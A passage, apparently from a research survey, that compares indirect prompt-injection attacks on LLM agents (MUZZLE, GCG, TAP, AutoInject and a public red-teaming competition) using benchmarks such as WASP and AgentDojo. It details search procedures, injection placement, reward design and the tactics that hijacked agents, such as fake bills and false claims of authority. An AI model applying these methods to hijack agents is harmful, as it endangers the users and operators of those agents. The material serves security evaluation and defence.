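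A low completion rate can mean that the model recognised the attack or that the attack took too many steps. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) makes this point about WASP and extends the benchmark with an injection that succeeds if the agent clicks one highlighted link. *ceLLMate* (2025) presents a defence, but WASP's fixed attacks completed their goals too rarely to test it. The researchers therefore wrote scripts that carried out all 12 GitLab goals directly, as a fully compromised agent would.

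Results also vary between sites. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested the same basic agent with several models, and injections diverted it in 36% to 61% of forum cases and 15% to 29% of GitLab cases.

### Choosing the location automatically

WASP uses injection locations picked by hand. Johnson and colleagues also picked theirs by hand and did not compare different places on the same page. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) automates both the choice of location and the wording of the injection.

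MUZZLE first runs the target agent on a normal task and records which parts of the site it reads and uses. A language model ranks those parts as places for an injection, based on how visible they are to the agent, what access an attacker would need and how much text would fit. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked part and runs the agent again to record where the text appears in the model's prompt. Another model then writes a readable injection and revises it, testing each version in that recorded prompt. The search resembles TAP and needs no gradients, but the attacker must see the traffic between a copy of the agent and its model while preparing the attack.

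Finally, MUZZLE places the injection on the site and runs the whole task. If the agent read the text and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites it. If the text was cut short or never reached the prompt, MUZZLE tries the next location.

The main tests used GPT-4o in BrowserUse, an open-source web agent, on copies of a code-hosting site, a forum and a marketplace. They covered 11 attacker goals, with five runs each. Two goals required the agent to move between applications, for instance from a marketplace listing to a company database. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct complete attacks across all models and agents, but this is also the total number of successful runs in their tables, so many of the attacks share a goal.

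The researchers also compared MUZZLE's injections with WASP's template, using ten runs on each of three applications. MUZZLE's injections completed their goals in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for the template. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers selected goals for which it had already found a complete attack. Still, it shows that a low attack success rate with fixed text can greatly understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

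A smaller experiment tested the effects of location and wording separately. The attack's goal was to add an unauthorised collaborator to a repository. Each combination of location and wording had five runs, with no retries.

| Location | Plain instruction | WASP template | MUZZLE's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random element | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue title | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest-ranked element | 0 | 0 | 2 |

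The entries count complete attacks. Most of the random locations failed because the attacking program could not write there, and the issue title failed because every injection exceeded its length limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model is more likely to obey the same text in one place than in another, even though success seems to need both a good location and good wording. On the forum, new posts failed because other posts quickly pushed them out of the agent's view. Replies to existing posts worked better.

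An evaluator should therefore first check whether the agent reads the text at a location at all. The ranking could differ for GCG strings. A string of 20 or 30 tokens may fit in a field that is too short for MUZZLE's paragraphs, but its effectiveness may also depend more on the exact text around it.

Results differed between agent programs running the same model. On the code-hosting site, BrowserUse adopted the attacker's goal in 11 of 15 runs and completed it in 3. Agent-E, which splits planning and browsing between two components, adopted it in 9 and completed it in 7. Syros and colleagues explain that Agent-E's planner receives only the success or failure of each step, so it can't detect that the browsing component has switched to the attacker's goal.

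Neither agent had a dedicated defence against injection, but the researchers later ran several detectors on the recorded text. Llama Guard 4 flagged 60% of the injections when tested on them alone, but only 14% when they were inside the page. DataSentinel flagged 1% alone and 32% inside the page, but it also flagged 5.5% of clean pages. A detector's score on isolated attack text is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on a website.

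### Current browser agents

Researchers still commonly test small open models on accessibility trees. *TimeWarp* (2026), for example, tests Llama-3.1-8B in BrowserGym. Commercial browser agents mostly use much larger models whose weights are private, so an attacker would have to rely on strings transferring from other models. Johnson and colleagues' strings failed even on two other small models. These experiments give little reason to expect transfer to recent frontier models, but that needs to be tested directly.

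Other changes also work against this attack. Some of the strings failed when the model reasoned before acting, and many current models now do so at length. An attacker could choose a different target, but the string would then have to work after reasoning the attacker can't predict. Some agents read screenshots instead of the accessibility tree, or use both. In a screenshot the string reaches the model as an image, and a search over text tokens doesn't control how the model represents that image. Live pages also change more than the fixed pages in the 200-task tests, and the login results suggest that such changes matter.

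Greater capability, however, removes some of the protection that WASP found. Of the models in its tests, o1 was diverted most often and completed the most attacks. In MUZZLE's forum tests, GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's goal in 10 runs and completed it in all of them, while GPT-4o adopted it in 12 and completed it in 7. Capability matters less when an attack needs only one click, which an 8-billion-parameter model could already perform.

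These results give evaluators of hosted agents more reason to test readable injections in well-chosen locations than to test strings optimised on Llama-3.1-8B. The 83% figure matters more for developers who build agents on unmodified open models, because an attacker can download the same weights and run the search on the page they plan to use.

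## Tool outputs: two kinds of automated search compared in AgentDojo

Johnson and colleagues tested optimised strings on web agents, and Syros and colleagues tested readable injections. The two studies used different agents and goals, so their results can't show which kind of search finds the stronger attack. Hofer and colleagues compared the two directly by running GCG and TAP on the same tasks in AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents work with tools such as email and bank accounts, and the attacker's text arrives in the tools' output.

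### Tasks, injection points and checks

AgentDojo simulates four domains: Workspace (email, a calendar and cloud storage), Banking (accounts and transactions), Travel (booking systems) and Slack (team messaging). The agent's tools read and change stored data, so an email the agent sends early in a task is still there when it later searches the mailbox. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Hofer and colleagues count more than 900 such pairs in the benchmark now.

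The simulated data contains marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, the description of a calendar event or the contents of a file. Before each run, the benchmark puts the attack text into these places and leaves the realistic content around it unchanged. In one test, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The calendar tool returns the event, and its description contains attack text meant to make the agent email a stranger.

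A program then checks the final state of the environment, so an agent that announces the email but never sends it counts as having resisted the attack. AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, and it can give the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user request. This last test shows whether an agent looks secure only because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's goal.

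An agent may never open the email or file that holds the injection. So when Hofer recorded the conversations for his searches, he put a unique marker in every possible injection point and used the one whose marker reached the prompt first. The attack success rates therefore mostly measure what happens once the agent has read the attacker's text. Retrieval failures, which mattered so much for documents and forum posts, have little effect on them.

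### How TAP writes an injection

TAP began as a jailbreak method, described in *Tree of Attacks* (2023). In that version, one language model writes several variations of a prompt, and the program discards those that have strayed from the harmful request. The target model answers the rest, and an evaluator model scores the answers. The best-scoring prompts go back to the first model for another round of variations. The paper's tests showed that the method needed both the branching into variations and the discarding to reach a high success rate with few queries.

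*StruQ* (2024) had already adapted TAP to injection in applications that answer a single prompt. The attacker wanted one short, fixed response, so a program could search the output for it without an evaluator model. Attacks on agents are harder to score. If the program records only whether the agent made the tool calls the attacker wanted, nearly every early attempt scores zero and the attacker model learns nothing from the failures.

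Hofer and colleagues therefore kept the evaluator. GPT-5-mini read the agent's first response to each injection and scored it from 1 to 10. It gave credit for partial progress, for example when the agent promised to do what the attacker asked or called the right tool with a wrong detail. The researchers removed the check for straying off topic because nearly every candidate was about the attacker's goal.

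In their main experiments GPT-5 was the attacker model. In single-task mode it received the conversation up to the injection, a description of the attacker's goal and a list of general persuasion strategies. The search then went as follows:

- It opened three separate conversations with the attacker model and asked for three injections in each, nine in all.
- It tried all nine on the agent and kept the eight with the highest scores.
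- It gave the attacker model the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls for each of the eight, and asked for three revisions of each, making 24 new candidates.
- It repeated the scoring and revision until it had tested five generations, or stopped early once a candidate scored high enough.

A full search tests 9 + 4 × 24 = 105 candidates.

A single-task injection could be up to 1,000 characters long, and the attacker model could use any wording for the goal. In universal mode, the model wrote a reusable prefix and suffix to go around any payload, and the program averaged the scores over a set of training tasks.

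### How the researchers set up GCG

The GCG attack used the arrangement described earlier, with 15 optimised tokens on each side of a fixed payload. Its target in each case was a sentence announcing the action, written by Claude Sonnet 4.

In the comparison of targets on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, strings optimised towards the sentence succeeded in about 13% of runs, compared with about 5% for strings optimised towards the exact tool call. Optimising towards the tool call would therefore have made the agent appear much safer, which matters to anyone who tests agents with GCG because the tool call looks like the more direct target.

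Each search ran for up to 800 steps and tested 256 candidates per step, of which the check on token boundaries rejected about 22. A full run therefore tested roughly 205,000 candidates, about 2,000 times as many as TAP, although most differed from the previous string by only one token.

### Success on two small open models

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each domain and combined them into 80 task pairs. For single-task attacks, they ran each search four times per pair with different random seeds, then tested every resulting injection six times, making 1,920 test runs per method and model. Repeated runs of one injection on one pair tend to give the same result, so the number of task pairs limits the precision more than the number of runs. The universal rates come from only four injections per method, each tested on all 80 pairs.

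| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| Plain instruction between random tokens | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | 7.2% |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | not tested |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | not tested |

The baselines and the Gemma results come from Hofer's thesis, which gives a slightly different rate for universal GCG on Qwen, 25.2%.

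Adding thirty random tokens to the payload did not raise its success rate, so GCG's gain comes from the search itself. GCG roughly doubled the success rate on Qwen, while TAP quadrupled it. Most attempts still failed, but the share of task pairs on which at least one of the four injections worked was much higher than the success rate per attempt. Against GPT-5, neither version of TAP exceeded a 5% success rate.

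Gemma completed only 40% of the user tasks without any attack, compared with 60% for Qwen. Hofer and colleagues suggest that this weakness may partly explain Gemma's resistance, since a model that struggles with its user's tool calls will struggle with the attacker's too. That may well be true for the plain instruction, but it explains less about single-task GCG, which worked nearly as well on Gemma as on Qwen. Hofer and colleagues also excluded a small Llama model because it made so many mistakes in ordinary tool calls that failed attacks would have been hard to interpret.

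Universal strings, which are shared by all tasks, did as well on Qwen as strings made for each task, but on Gemma they barely improved on the plain instruction. Hofer and colleagues suggest that they did well on Qwen because optimising over many tasks helps the search escape poor solutions. In the thesis, Hofer offers a simpler explanation for Qwen, that one of the four searches happened to find an unusually good string, and gives an example with a 53.3% success rate. If that figure covers all 80 pairs, the other three strings averaged about 16%, below the single-task rate.

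TAP did not run on Gemma because no available software could serve the model with a tool-calling template. Qwen is therefore the only open model in the comparison between the two methods.

### The attacker model's share of TAP's success

TAP's results depend heavily on the model that writes the injections. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, single-task success on Qwen fell from 44.6% to 36.6%. Universal success fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, which is less than half of universal GCG's rate and no better than the plain instruction. TAP therefore beats GCG in the universal setting only when the attacker model is strong.

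The size of this effect is uncertain because the thesis and the later paper name different attacker models for the same result. Both report 45.2% for universal TAP on Qwen, but the thesis lists the attacker as GPT-5-mini and the paper lists it as GPT-5. Both also report 36.6% for single-task attacks with GPT-5-mini, so the single-task comparison is more reliable.

Refusals explain some of the weaker model's trouble. GPT-5-mini often declined to write injections, and it sometimes returned correctly formatted text that warned the agent about the attack. In an early version of the experiment, 47% of the final injections were empty or contained a refusal. Changes to the instructions for the attacker and the evaluator reduced this to 23%. Anyone who uses a safety-trained model to generate attacks should count such cases separately, because otherwise its refusals will look like resistance in the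 agent.

### Differences between domains

The overall rates hide large differences between the four domains. Hofer's thesis gives these figures for Qwen3-4B, with 20 task pairs in each domain:

| Domain | Utility without attack | Plain instruction | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG | Universal TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 40% | 25.0% | 40.6% | 33.3% | 67.3% |
| Banking | 60% | 20.0% | 26.2% | 24.5% | 48.4% |
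| Travel | 60% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 42.7% |
| Workspace | 80% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 20.8% | 20.5% |

Single-task GCG succeeded about three times as often in Slack as in Workspace, mostly because the plain instruction already succeeded in a quarter of Slack runs and in none of the Workspace runs. Subtracting the plain instruction's success rate leaves a gain of 14 to 16 percentage points in Slack, Travel and Workspace, and 6 in Banking. Reporting only the combined rates would therefore make Slack agents look especially vulnerable to optimised strings, when they are mainly vulnerable to plain instructions.

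The gain from universal TAP varied more, from about 20 points in Workspace to more than 40 in Slack and Travel. Workspace was also the only domain where GCG kept up with TAP. There are two possible explanations, both untested. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Workspace tasks may suit token-level search better. The thesis also remarks that developers' training data may contain more examples of injections in emails and documents than in other settings, and training on readable injections would probably teach a model to resist TAP's attacks more than GCG's.

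Hofer and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a model uses tools and how hard it is to hijack, but this pattern doesn't hold across domains. Qwen was most capable in Workspace, where attacks were least successful, and least capable in Slack, where they were most successful. This is weak evidence because each utility figure covers only five user tasks, but it suggests that the tasks and the attacker's goals affect attack success at least as much as the model's general competence.

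### Tasks and domains outside the search

The universal searches used 18 task pairs from Workspace, Banking and Slack. They excluded Travel, which served as a test of whether an injection still works in an unfamiliar domain.

On Qwen, universal GCG succeeded in 12.5% of Travel runs, about half its overall rate. Most of the drop probably reflects how hard Travel is for this kind of attack rather than a failure to generalise, because even the single-task strings, which the search had optimised on the Travel tasks, succeeded in only 15.0% of runs. Universal TAP reached 42.7% on Travel, barely below its overall rate. Its injections mostly claimed authority over the agent or pretended that the tool result had ended, and neither tactic depends on whether the agent is booking a hotel or reading a calendar.

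The three familiar domains provide clearer signs of overfitting. Averaged over Qwen and Gemma, universal GCG succeeded in 25.7% of runs when the search had used both the user task and the attacker's goal, and in 8.3% when it had used neither. TAP's success rate, averaged over Qwen and GPT-5, fell only from 28.2% to 23.8%. Because the two averages cover different models, only the size of each drop is comparable. Just 12 of the task pairs in these domains were entirely new, and they may have been harder than the others.

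GCG also had only eighteen training contexts, and its weaker generalisation here may be due more to that small training set than to a general limitation of optimised tokens. Pasquini and colleagues drew their training contexts from about a million possible combinations, and their triggers still worked well on new ones.

### Where the tokens go and how the search chooses them

Hofer and colleagues tested Qwen in the Workspace domain with the 30 optimised tokens in different positions, keeping the payload in the same place in the tool result.

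| Position of the optimised tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 before the payload and 15 after | about 14% |
| All 30 before | about 8% |
| All 30 after | about 3% |

The test covered only 20 task pairs, so the confidence intervals are wide. Still, the placement of the tokens matters for measurement. GCG jailbreaks normally use a suffix, and a tester who did the same with tool results would have found a success rate of about 3%, while a different arrangement of the same number of tokens gave 14%. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that tokens before the payload can change how the model reads it, whereas tokens after it can only affect what the model does next.

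The version of GCG that proposed tokens at random succeeded in about 33% of runs in Slack and Workspace, compared with about 25% for the original. The two versions had almost identical loss curves, so the difference in success is probably noise.

If random proposals work as well as gradient-guided ones, an attacker does not need gradients, only a way to compute the target sentence's probability. This makes little practical difference for a model with public weights, because the attacker has the gradients anyway. It would matter for a hosted service that returned token probabilities, although the random version still needed as many as 205,000 evaluations for one string.

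### Run times

On one H200 graphics processor, a single-task search took about 1.5 hours with GCG and 0.6 hours with TAP. A universal search took 21.9 hours with GCG and 2.4 hours with TAP. The universal GCG search takes this long because the program has to compute the loss on all 18 training pairs for each candidate.

A universal GCG search takes longer than a single-task search but uses less processor time per task. Running four single-task searches for each of the 80 pairs takes about 480 hours of processor time, while the four universal searches took about 88. An attacker who expects many different victims therefore saves computation by using a universal string, provided it works as well as it did on Qwen.

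TAP was quicker than GCG, but the figures don't show that it used less computing power overall. TAP's times include waiting for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, but don't measure how much computation those servers did.

### Wording, computing effort or the wrong objective

Hofer and colleagues give two explanations for GCG's lower success. In the abstract, they attribute it to unstable optimisation under a reasonable compute budget. In the discussion, they argue that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. If limited compute is the cause, longer searches should close much of the gap. If meaning matters more, a persuasive paragraph should outperform a plain sentence surrounded by 30 meaningless tokens, however long the search runs.

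There is good evidence that the searches on Qwen stopped too soon. The average loss was still falling slowly at step 800. Of 960 GCG runs that Hofer's thesis tallies, only 129 ended with the model writing the target sentence, so the large majority never achieved what the search was trying to achieve. The thesis also groups 816 injections by their final loss:

| Final loss | Injections | Share that succeeded |
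|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 9 | 44.4% |
| 1–2 | 52 | 40.4% |
| 2–3 | 74 | 28.4% |
| 3–4 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Above 4 | 630 | 17.1% |

More than three quarters of the injections finished with a loss above 4, which means the model gave the target sentence a probability below 2%. Those with a loss under 2 succeeded more than twice as often. These rates aren't directly comparable with TAP's 44.6%, because the counts behind them match a more generous rule, under which an injection succeeds if it works in at least one of its six tests. The trend may exaggerate the benefit of a longer search, because some task pairs are probably easy enough that the loss falls quickly and the attack would have worked anyway.

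A smaller experiment suggests that GCG can do better in AgentDojo than it did here. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested an agent based on Llama3-8B on 16 AgentDojo cases. GCG raised the success rate from 6.25% to 56.25%, or from one case to nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the higher rate runs from about 33% to 77%, and the model and tasks differed from those in the larger experiment. The paper also found GCG less effective in AgentDojo than in InjecAgent, an older benchmark, and suggests that the search is harder because AgentDojo's prompts are longer, averaging 3,823 tokens against 1,033 in InjecAgent. If that is right, a fair test of GCG needs more compute as the agent's prompt gets longer, and the amount used in chatbot experiments will be too small.

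A shortage of compute alone does not easily explain other results. On Gemma, the loss fell quickly over the first 60 steps and then levelled off at around 10, so a longer run of the same search would probably have achieved little. The loss also predicted the agent's behaviour poorly. Nearly two thirds of the successful injections in the table had a loss above 4, while more than half of the injections with the lowest losses failed. One injection with a final loss of 27 worked in all its tests, even though the model gave the target sentence a probability of almost zero. Hofer suggests that the plainly worded payload is sometimes enough even when the tokens around it are far from optimal.

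That mismatch suggests a third explanation, that part of TAP's advantage may come from a better objective rather than from readable text. GCG optimises for one particular sentence, but an agent can obey the attacker after writing many other sentences, or write that sentence and then make the wrong call. TAP scores each candidate by what the agent actually writes and which tools it calls. Its scoring was still unreliable. Only 52.3% of the injections that GPT-5-mini judged successful against Qwen actually worked, so many searches stopped early with an injection that then failed. A stricter evaluator could have raised TAP's success rate.

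TAP needed little searching, which is the best evidence that wording matters. Against Qwen, a general claim of authority often worked as the first or second candidate. One universal injection in the thesis was the only candidate tested in its search, took about six minutes to produce, and succeeded in 56.9% of runs. In such cases the tree search contributed almost nothing, and the success came from the attacker model's skill and the list of strategies in its instructions.

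Hofer and colleagues compared their attacks only with a bare instruction and random tokens, not with hand-written templates, although AgentDojo includes some simple ones. A persuasive paragraph beat the bare instruction on Qwen, but a good hand-written template might have done just as well, so it is unclear how much of the gain needs automation.

TAP could also write 1,000 characters and restate the goal, for example by spelling out the exact tool and arguments so that a small model didn't have to work them out. GCG was limited to 30 tokens and could not change the payload. To separate the effect of wording from that of the search method, an experiment would need to give both methods the same length and payload, choose both final strings by the agent's actions, and run GCG for several different numbers of steps. Hofer proposes a related combination, in which GCG starts from a readable template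 and refines parts of it. Pasquini and colleagues tried something similar with their triggers and found slightly lower success on the model they were attacking, so the combination may not help.

More steps or restarts would probably have raised GCG's 23% on Qwen, but there is little sign that this alone would have brought it level with TAP. The claim that meaning matters more than tokens is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because TAP and GCG also differed in length, payload and objective.

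Even so, later work has mainly treated the result as a ranking of methods. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, cites it as showing that black-box search outperforms GCG. It also points out that benchmarks built on white-box attacks can't cover proprietary models, which gives testers a practical reason to prefer methods like TAP. But an attacker who has downloaded an open model's weights, such as Qwen's, can run both GCG and TAP, so a tester measuring the risk from such an attacker should try both and report whichever works better on each task.

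## Frontier models: which attacks carry over

Frontier models, the most capable of the day, are mostly available only as hosted services, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from an open model or on black-box search.

### GCG strings from Qwen3-4B on seven other models

Hofer and colleagues tested whether strings that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B also worked, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 AgentDojo task pairs from all four domains and kept only cases where the string had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once. The attack success rates on Qwen3-4B are therefore much higher here than the 23% and 24% in the full experiment.

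| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

A model's size alone doesn't stop transfer. Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model, yet the universal strings kept more than 60% of their original success on it. They also lost less than the single-task strings on every Qwen model, perhaps because a string that has to work in 18 contexts depends less on the details of any one prompt.

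Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are the main barrier to transfer. That is plausible, but every target outside the Qwen family was a hosted commercial model, so the test can't separate the effect of a different model family from the effect of a large developer's safety training. Testing a small open model from another developer would have helped to separate them. Johnson and colleagues' web strings failed on two such models, but it isn't clear that either model could operate the agent.

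The rates also include attacks that would have succeeded with the payload alone, and a larger Qwen model might follow some payloads without any optimised tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the optimised tokens probably contributed to the 7.7% rate, since *Learning to Inject* reports that a plain instruction succeeded in only 0.5% of cases across the whole of AgentDojo. This comparison is rough because the 20 selected task pairs may be easier than average.

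All the strings came from a single small model, and most of the GCG searches on it stopped well short of their target. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that optimising over several source models at once could raise transfer between model families. The figures below 2% are good evidence that the simplest version of the attack, running GCG on one downloaded model and planting the result, rarely works. They don't show how well an attacker with more resources could do.

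### Readable attacks written for GPT-5

TAP can search against a hosted model directly. With GPT-5 as both the injection writer and the target, single-task attacks succeeded in 4.5% of runs and universal attacks in 4.7%. Single-task attacks worked at least once on about 11 of the 80 task pairs (14%), compared with about 24 (30%) for universal attacks. The universal attacks therefore worked on more pairs, but less reliably on each. An attacker who can plant text in many places would probably prefer this broader coverage.

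The universal injections worked as well on new task combinations within the three training domains as on familiar ones, but they never succeeded in Travel, a domain the search had not used. On Qwen3-4B, by contrast, universal TAP had done almost as well in Travel as in the training domains.

These rates may underestimate how often TAP can succeed against GPT-5. The evaluator model probably stopped some searches too early, as it did on Qwen, since only 29.4% of the injections it judged successful worked. The rates also depended on the attacker model, falling to 2.8% and 0.4% when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the injections.

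GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to different kinds of text. Most of the successful injections against Qwen, with their claims of authority and false endings to the tool result, were what Hofer and colleagues call coercive. GPT-5 tended to ignore such text and continue with the user's task. The injections that did succeed fitted that task. Hofer and colleagues describe two types:

- In the first, the injection looks like the document the user asked the agent to process, and the attacker's details appear where such a document would normally have details of that kind. When the user asked GPT-5 to deal with a bill, for instance, it adopted false payment details even though it had noticed that the account number looked odd and had asked about it.
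- In the second, the injection presents the attacker's action as a step that has to happen before the user's own request can go ahead.

A likely reason is that text telling the model to abandon its task openly conflicts with its training to put the user above tool output. A false bill doesn't, because the agent has to use a bill's contents to pay it, and the model would have to judge whether those contents are genuine. Completing the user's task also now seems to require the attacker's action, so the two no longer compete. This explanation is based on reading successful examples, and Hofer and colleagues don't report how often each type of attack succeeded. It is therefore better supported as an account of why those attacks worked than as a ranking of attack types.

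GPT-5 also often asked questions instead of acting, even when the injection told it not to ask any. AgentDojo has no simulated user to answer, so the attack ends there and counts as a failure. In real use, the question gives the user a chance to notice the attack, but a hurried user might approve the action.

### How AutoInject learns a suffix

*Learning to Inject* reports much higher success on hosted models with a method called AutoInject. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which is added to the end of a fixed injection. Reinforcement learning trains this small model to write suffixes that earn a high reward. The attacker needs to query the agent and find out whether it took the intended action, but needs no gradients or token probabilities from the target.

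The difficulty is that nearly all early suffixes fail. If the reward recorded only success, every suffix would score zero and the small model would have nothing to learn from. AutoInject therefore adds a comparison. GPT-4o-mini reads each new suffix alongside the best one so far and decides which is more likely to work, and the program uses the probability it gives to the new suffix as a score. The total reward is

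$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{sec}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{util}} + \gamma\,r_{\text{pref}},$$

where r_sec is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, r_util is 1 if it also completed the user's task, and r_pref is the comparison score. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in stages to 0.1 halfway through the query budget, so the comparison matters most while real successes are rare.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares suffixes within a group of eight. In an invented example with a group of four, every suffix fails to hijack the agent, the agent completes the user's task each time, and the comparison scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At the start of the search, the rewards are 0.38, 0.54, 0.70 and 0.86. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The update makes the last two suffixes more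 likely and the first two less likely. Without the comparison scores, all four would earn 0.3, so the update could not favour any of them.

The search starts over for each pair of user task and attacker goal. It stops when a suffix leads the target agent to complete both, or after 260 queries to that agent.

| Target | Best hand-written template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
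| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

### Why AutoInject did better than GCG

These results are consistent with the failure of GCG strings to transfer, because AutoInject ran its search on the model it was attacking. AutoInject's reward also measures what the agent does, whereas GCG only raises the probability of one announcement sentence.

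The text around the optimised tokens also differed. GCG used a bare payload. According to the appendix of *Learning to Inject*, AutoInject's suffix comes after AgentDojo's "important instructions" template, which impersonates the user and promises that the agent can return to the original task afterwards. Without any suffix, that template succeeded in 23.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1.2% on GPT-5-nano, so the suffix search accounts for nearly all of AutoInject's success on GPT-5-nano.

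Much of the gain on weaker models seems to come from trying many times. In the Banking domain, the researchers switched off both the training and the comparison, so the small model only wrote suffixes and the program kept the best. This succeeded in 90.5% of cases on GPT-4.1-nano, against 97.7% for the full method, but in only 17.4% on GPT-5-nano, against 36.6%. A random search with the same reward also did worse than AutoInject on the harder models, so the learning does help when the target is difficult to hijack.

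AutoInject's way of counting successes probably makes it look stronger beside Hofer and colleagues' results. It appears to count a task pair as broken if the search found a suffix that worked, and its 42.5% on Qwen3-4B is exactly 34 of 80 pairs. Hofer and colleagues average repeated tests of each finished injection. AutoInject's counting would also explain why the GPT-5-nano agent completed 90% of user tasks under attack but only 80% without an attack. *Learning to Inject* attributes this increase to the reward for completing the user's task, but its measure can count a task as complete if the agent completed it in any attempt.

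The paper's claim that AutoInject beats TAP has also become weaker. The paper compares AutoInject's 42.5% on Qwen with the 36.6% TAP achieved using GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, but a later TAP result using GPT-5 reached 44.6%.

All the hosted models in these tests were small or old. The researchers also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, but it kept asking for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo can't handle. AutoInject's results are therefore good evidence that hosting a model doesn't protect it from optimised strings, but weak evidence about the strongest models.

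The transfer results are harder to interpret. The researchers trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano with Banking tasks, then tried them on other models. On GPT-4o-mini, the suffixes succeeded in 45% of cases with a single attacker goal in Banking and in 48% on eight task pairs from all four domains. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same two tests gave 1.7% and 55.8%. The gap between the Gemini results probably reflects the choice of tasks more than the suffixes. The comparison also omits the template alone, which had succeeded in about 23% of cases on the full benchmark for both models.

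Some of the suffixes that recurred across tasks look like nonsense, with one word from church liturgy repeated among unrelated words. The most successful of these worked on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 task pairs (7.4%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only 2 with GPT-5-nano. The Gemini result is well below the template's own rate on that model, so it isn't evidence that the strange words helped. The researchers suspect that the strange words came from examples in the small model's instructions.

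### A public competition with 13 models

Human attackers can also target frontier models directly. The largest set of such attempts comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The UK and US government AI institutes and several developers took part in the project, and the paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

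The competition used 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 in which the agent operated a graphical interface. Each began with a recorded conversation in which the agent was already working on a task for its user. Participants could fill one marked place in an email, file or web page. They saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged the reply.

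The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because they count every attempt, including first drafts and attempts by beginners. Given time, the many participants together broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of them.

The success rate also varied by carrier, from 4.8% with ordinary tools to 3.1% with graphical interfaces and 2.5% in coding. These are averages, and models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% with graphical interfaces, about twice its rate with tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding was harder to attack because those scenarios used real transcripts, which may resemble the data developers use in safety training. If so, the artificial scenarios exaggerate the risk with tools, but the researchers didn't test this.

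### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each model and scenario, and ran each one once on every model that could accept it. They included two models that hadn't been in the competition.

Transfer rates depended heavily on both the source model and the target. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every model except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time.

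Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the way the attacks were selected could explain part of the pattern. The Opus attacks come only from scenarios where someone broke Opus, and those scenarios may be easier on every model. Participants could also reuse an attack that had worked on one model against the others. Measuring how much the attacks themselves contribute would require comparing attacks developed against different models within the same scenario.

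Across the whole selection, about 67 attacks (2.5%) succeeded on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those were first found on Opus 4.5 itself, because the researchers didn't exclude the source model. The rate for attacks found on other models is therefore below 2%, similar to the rate for GCG strings from Qwen3-4B on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readable attacks from weaker models thus seem to transfer about as rarely as optimised tokens.

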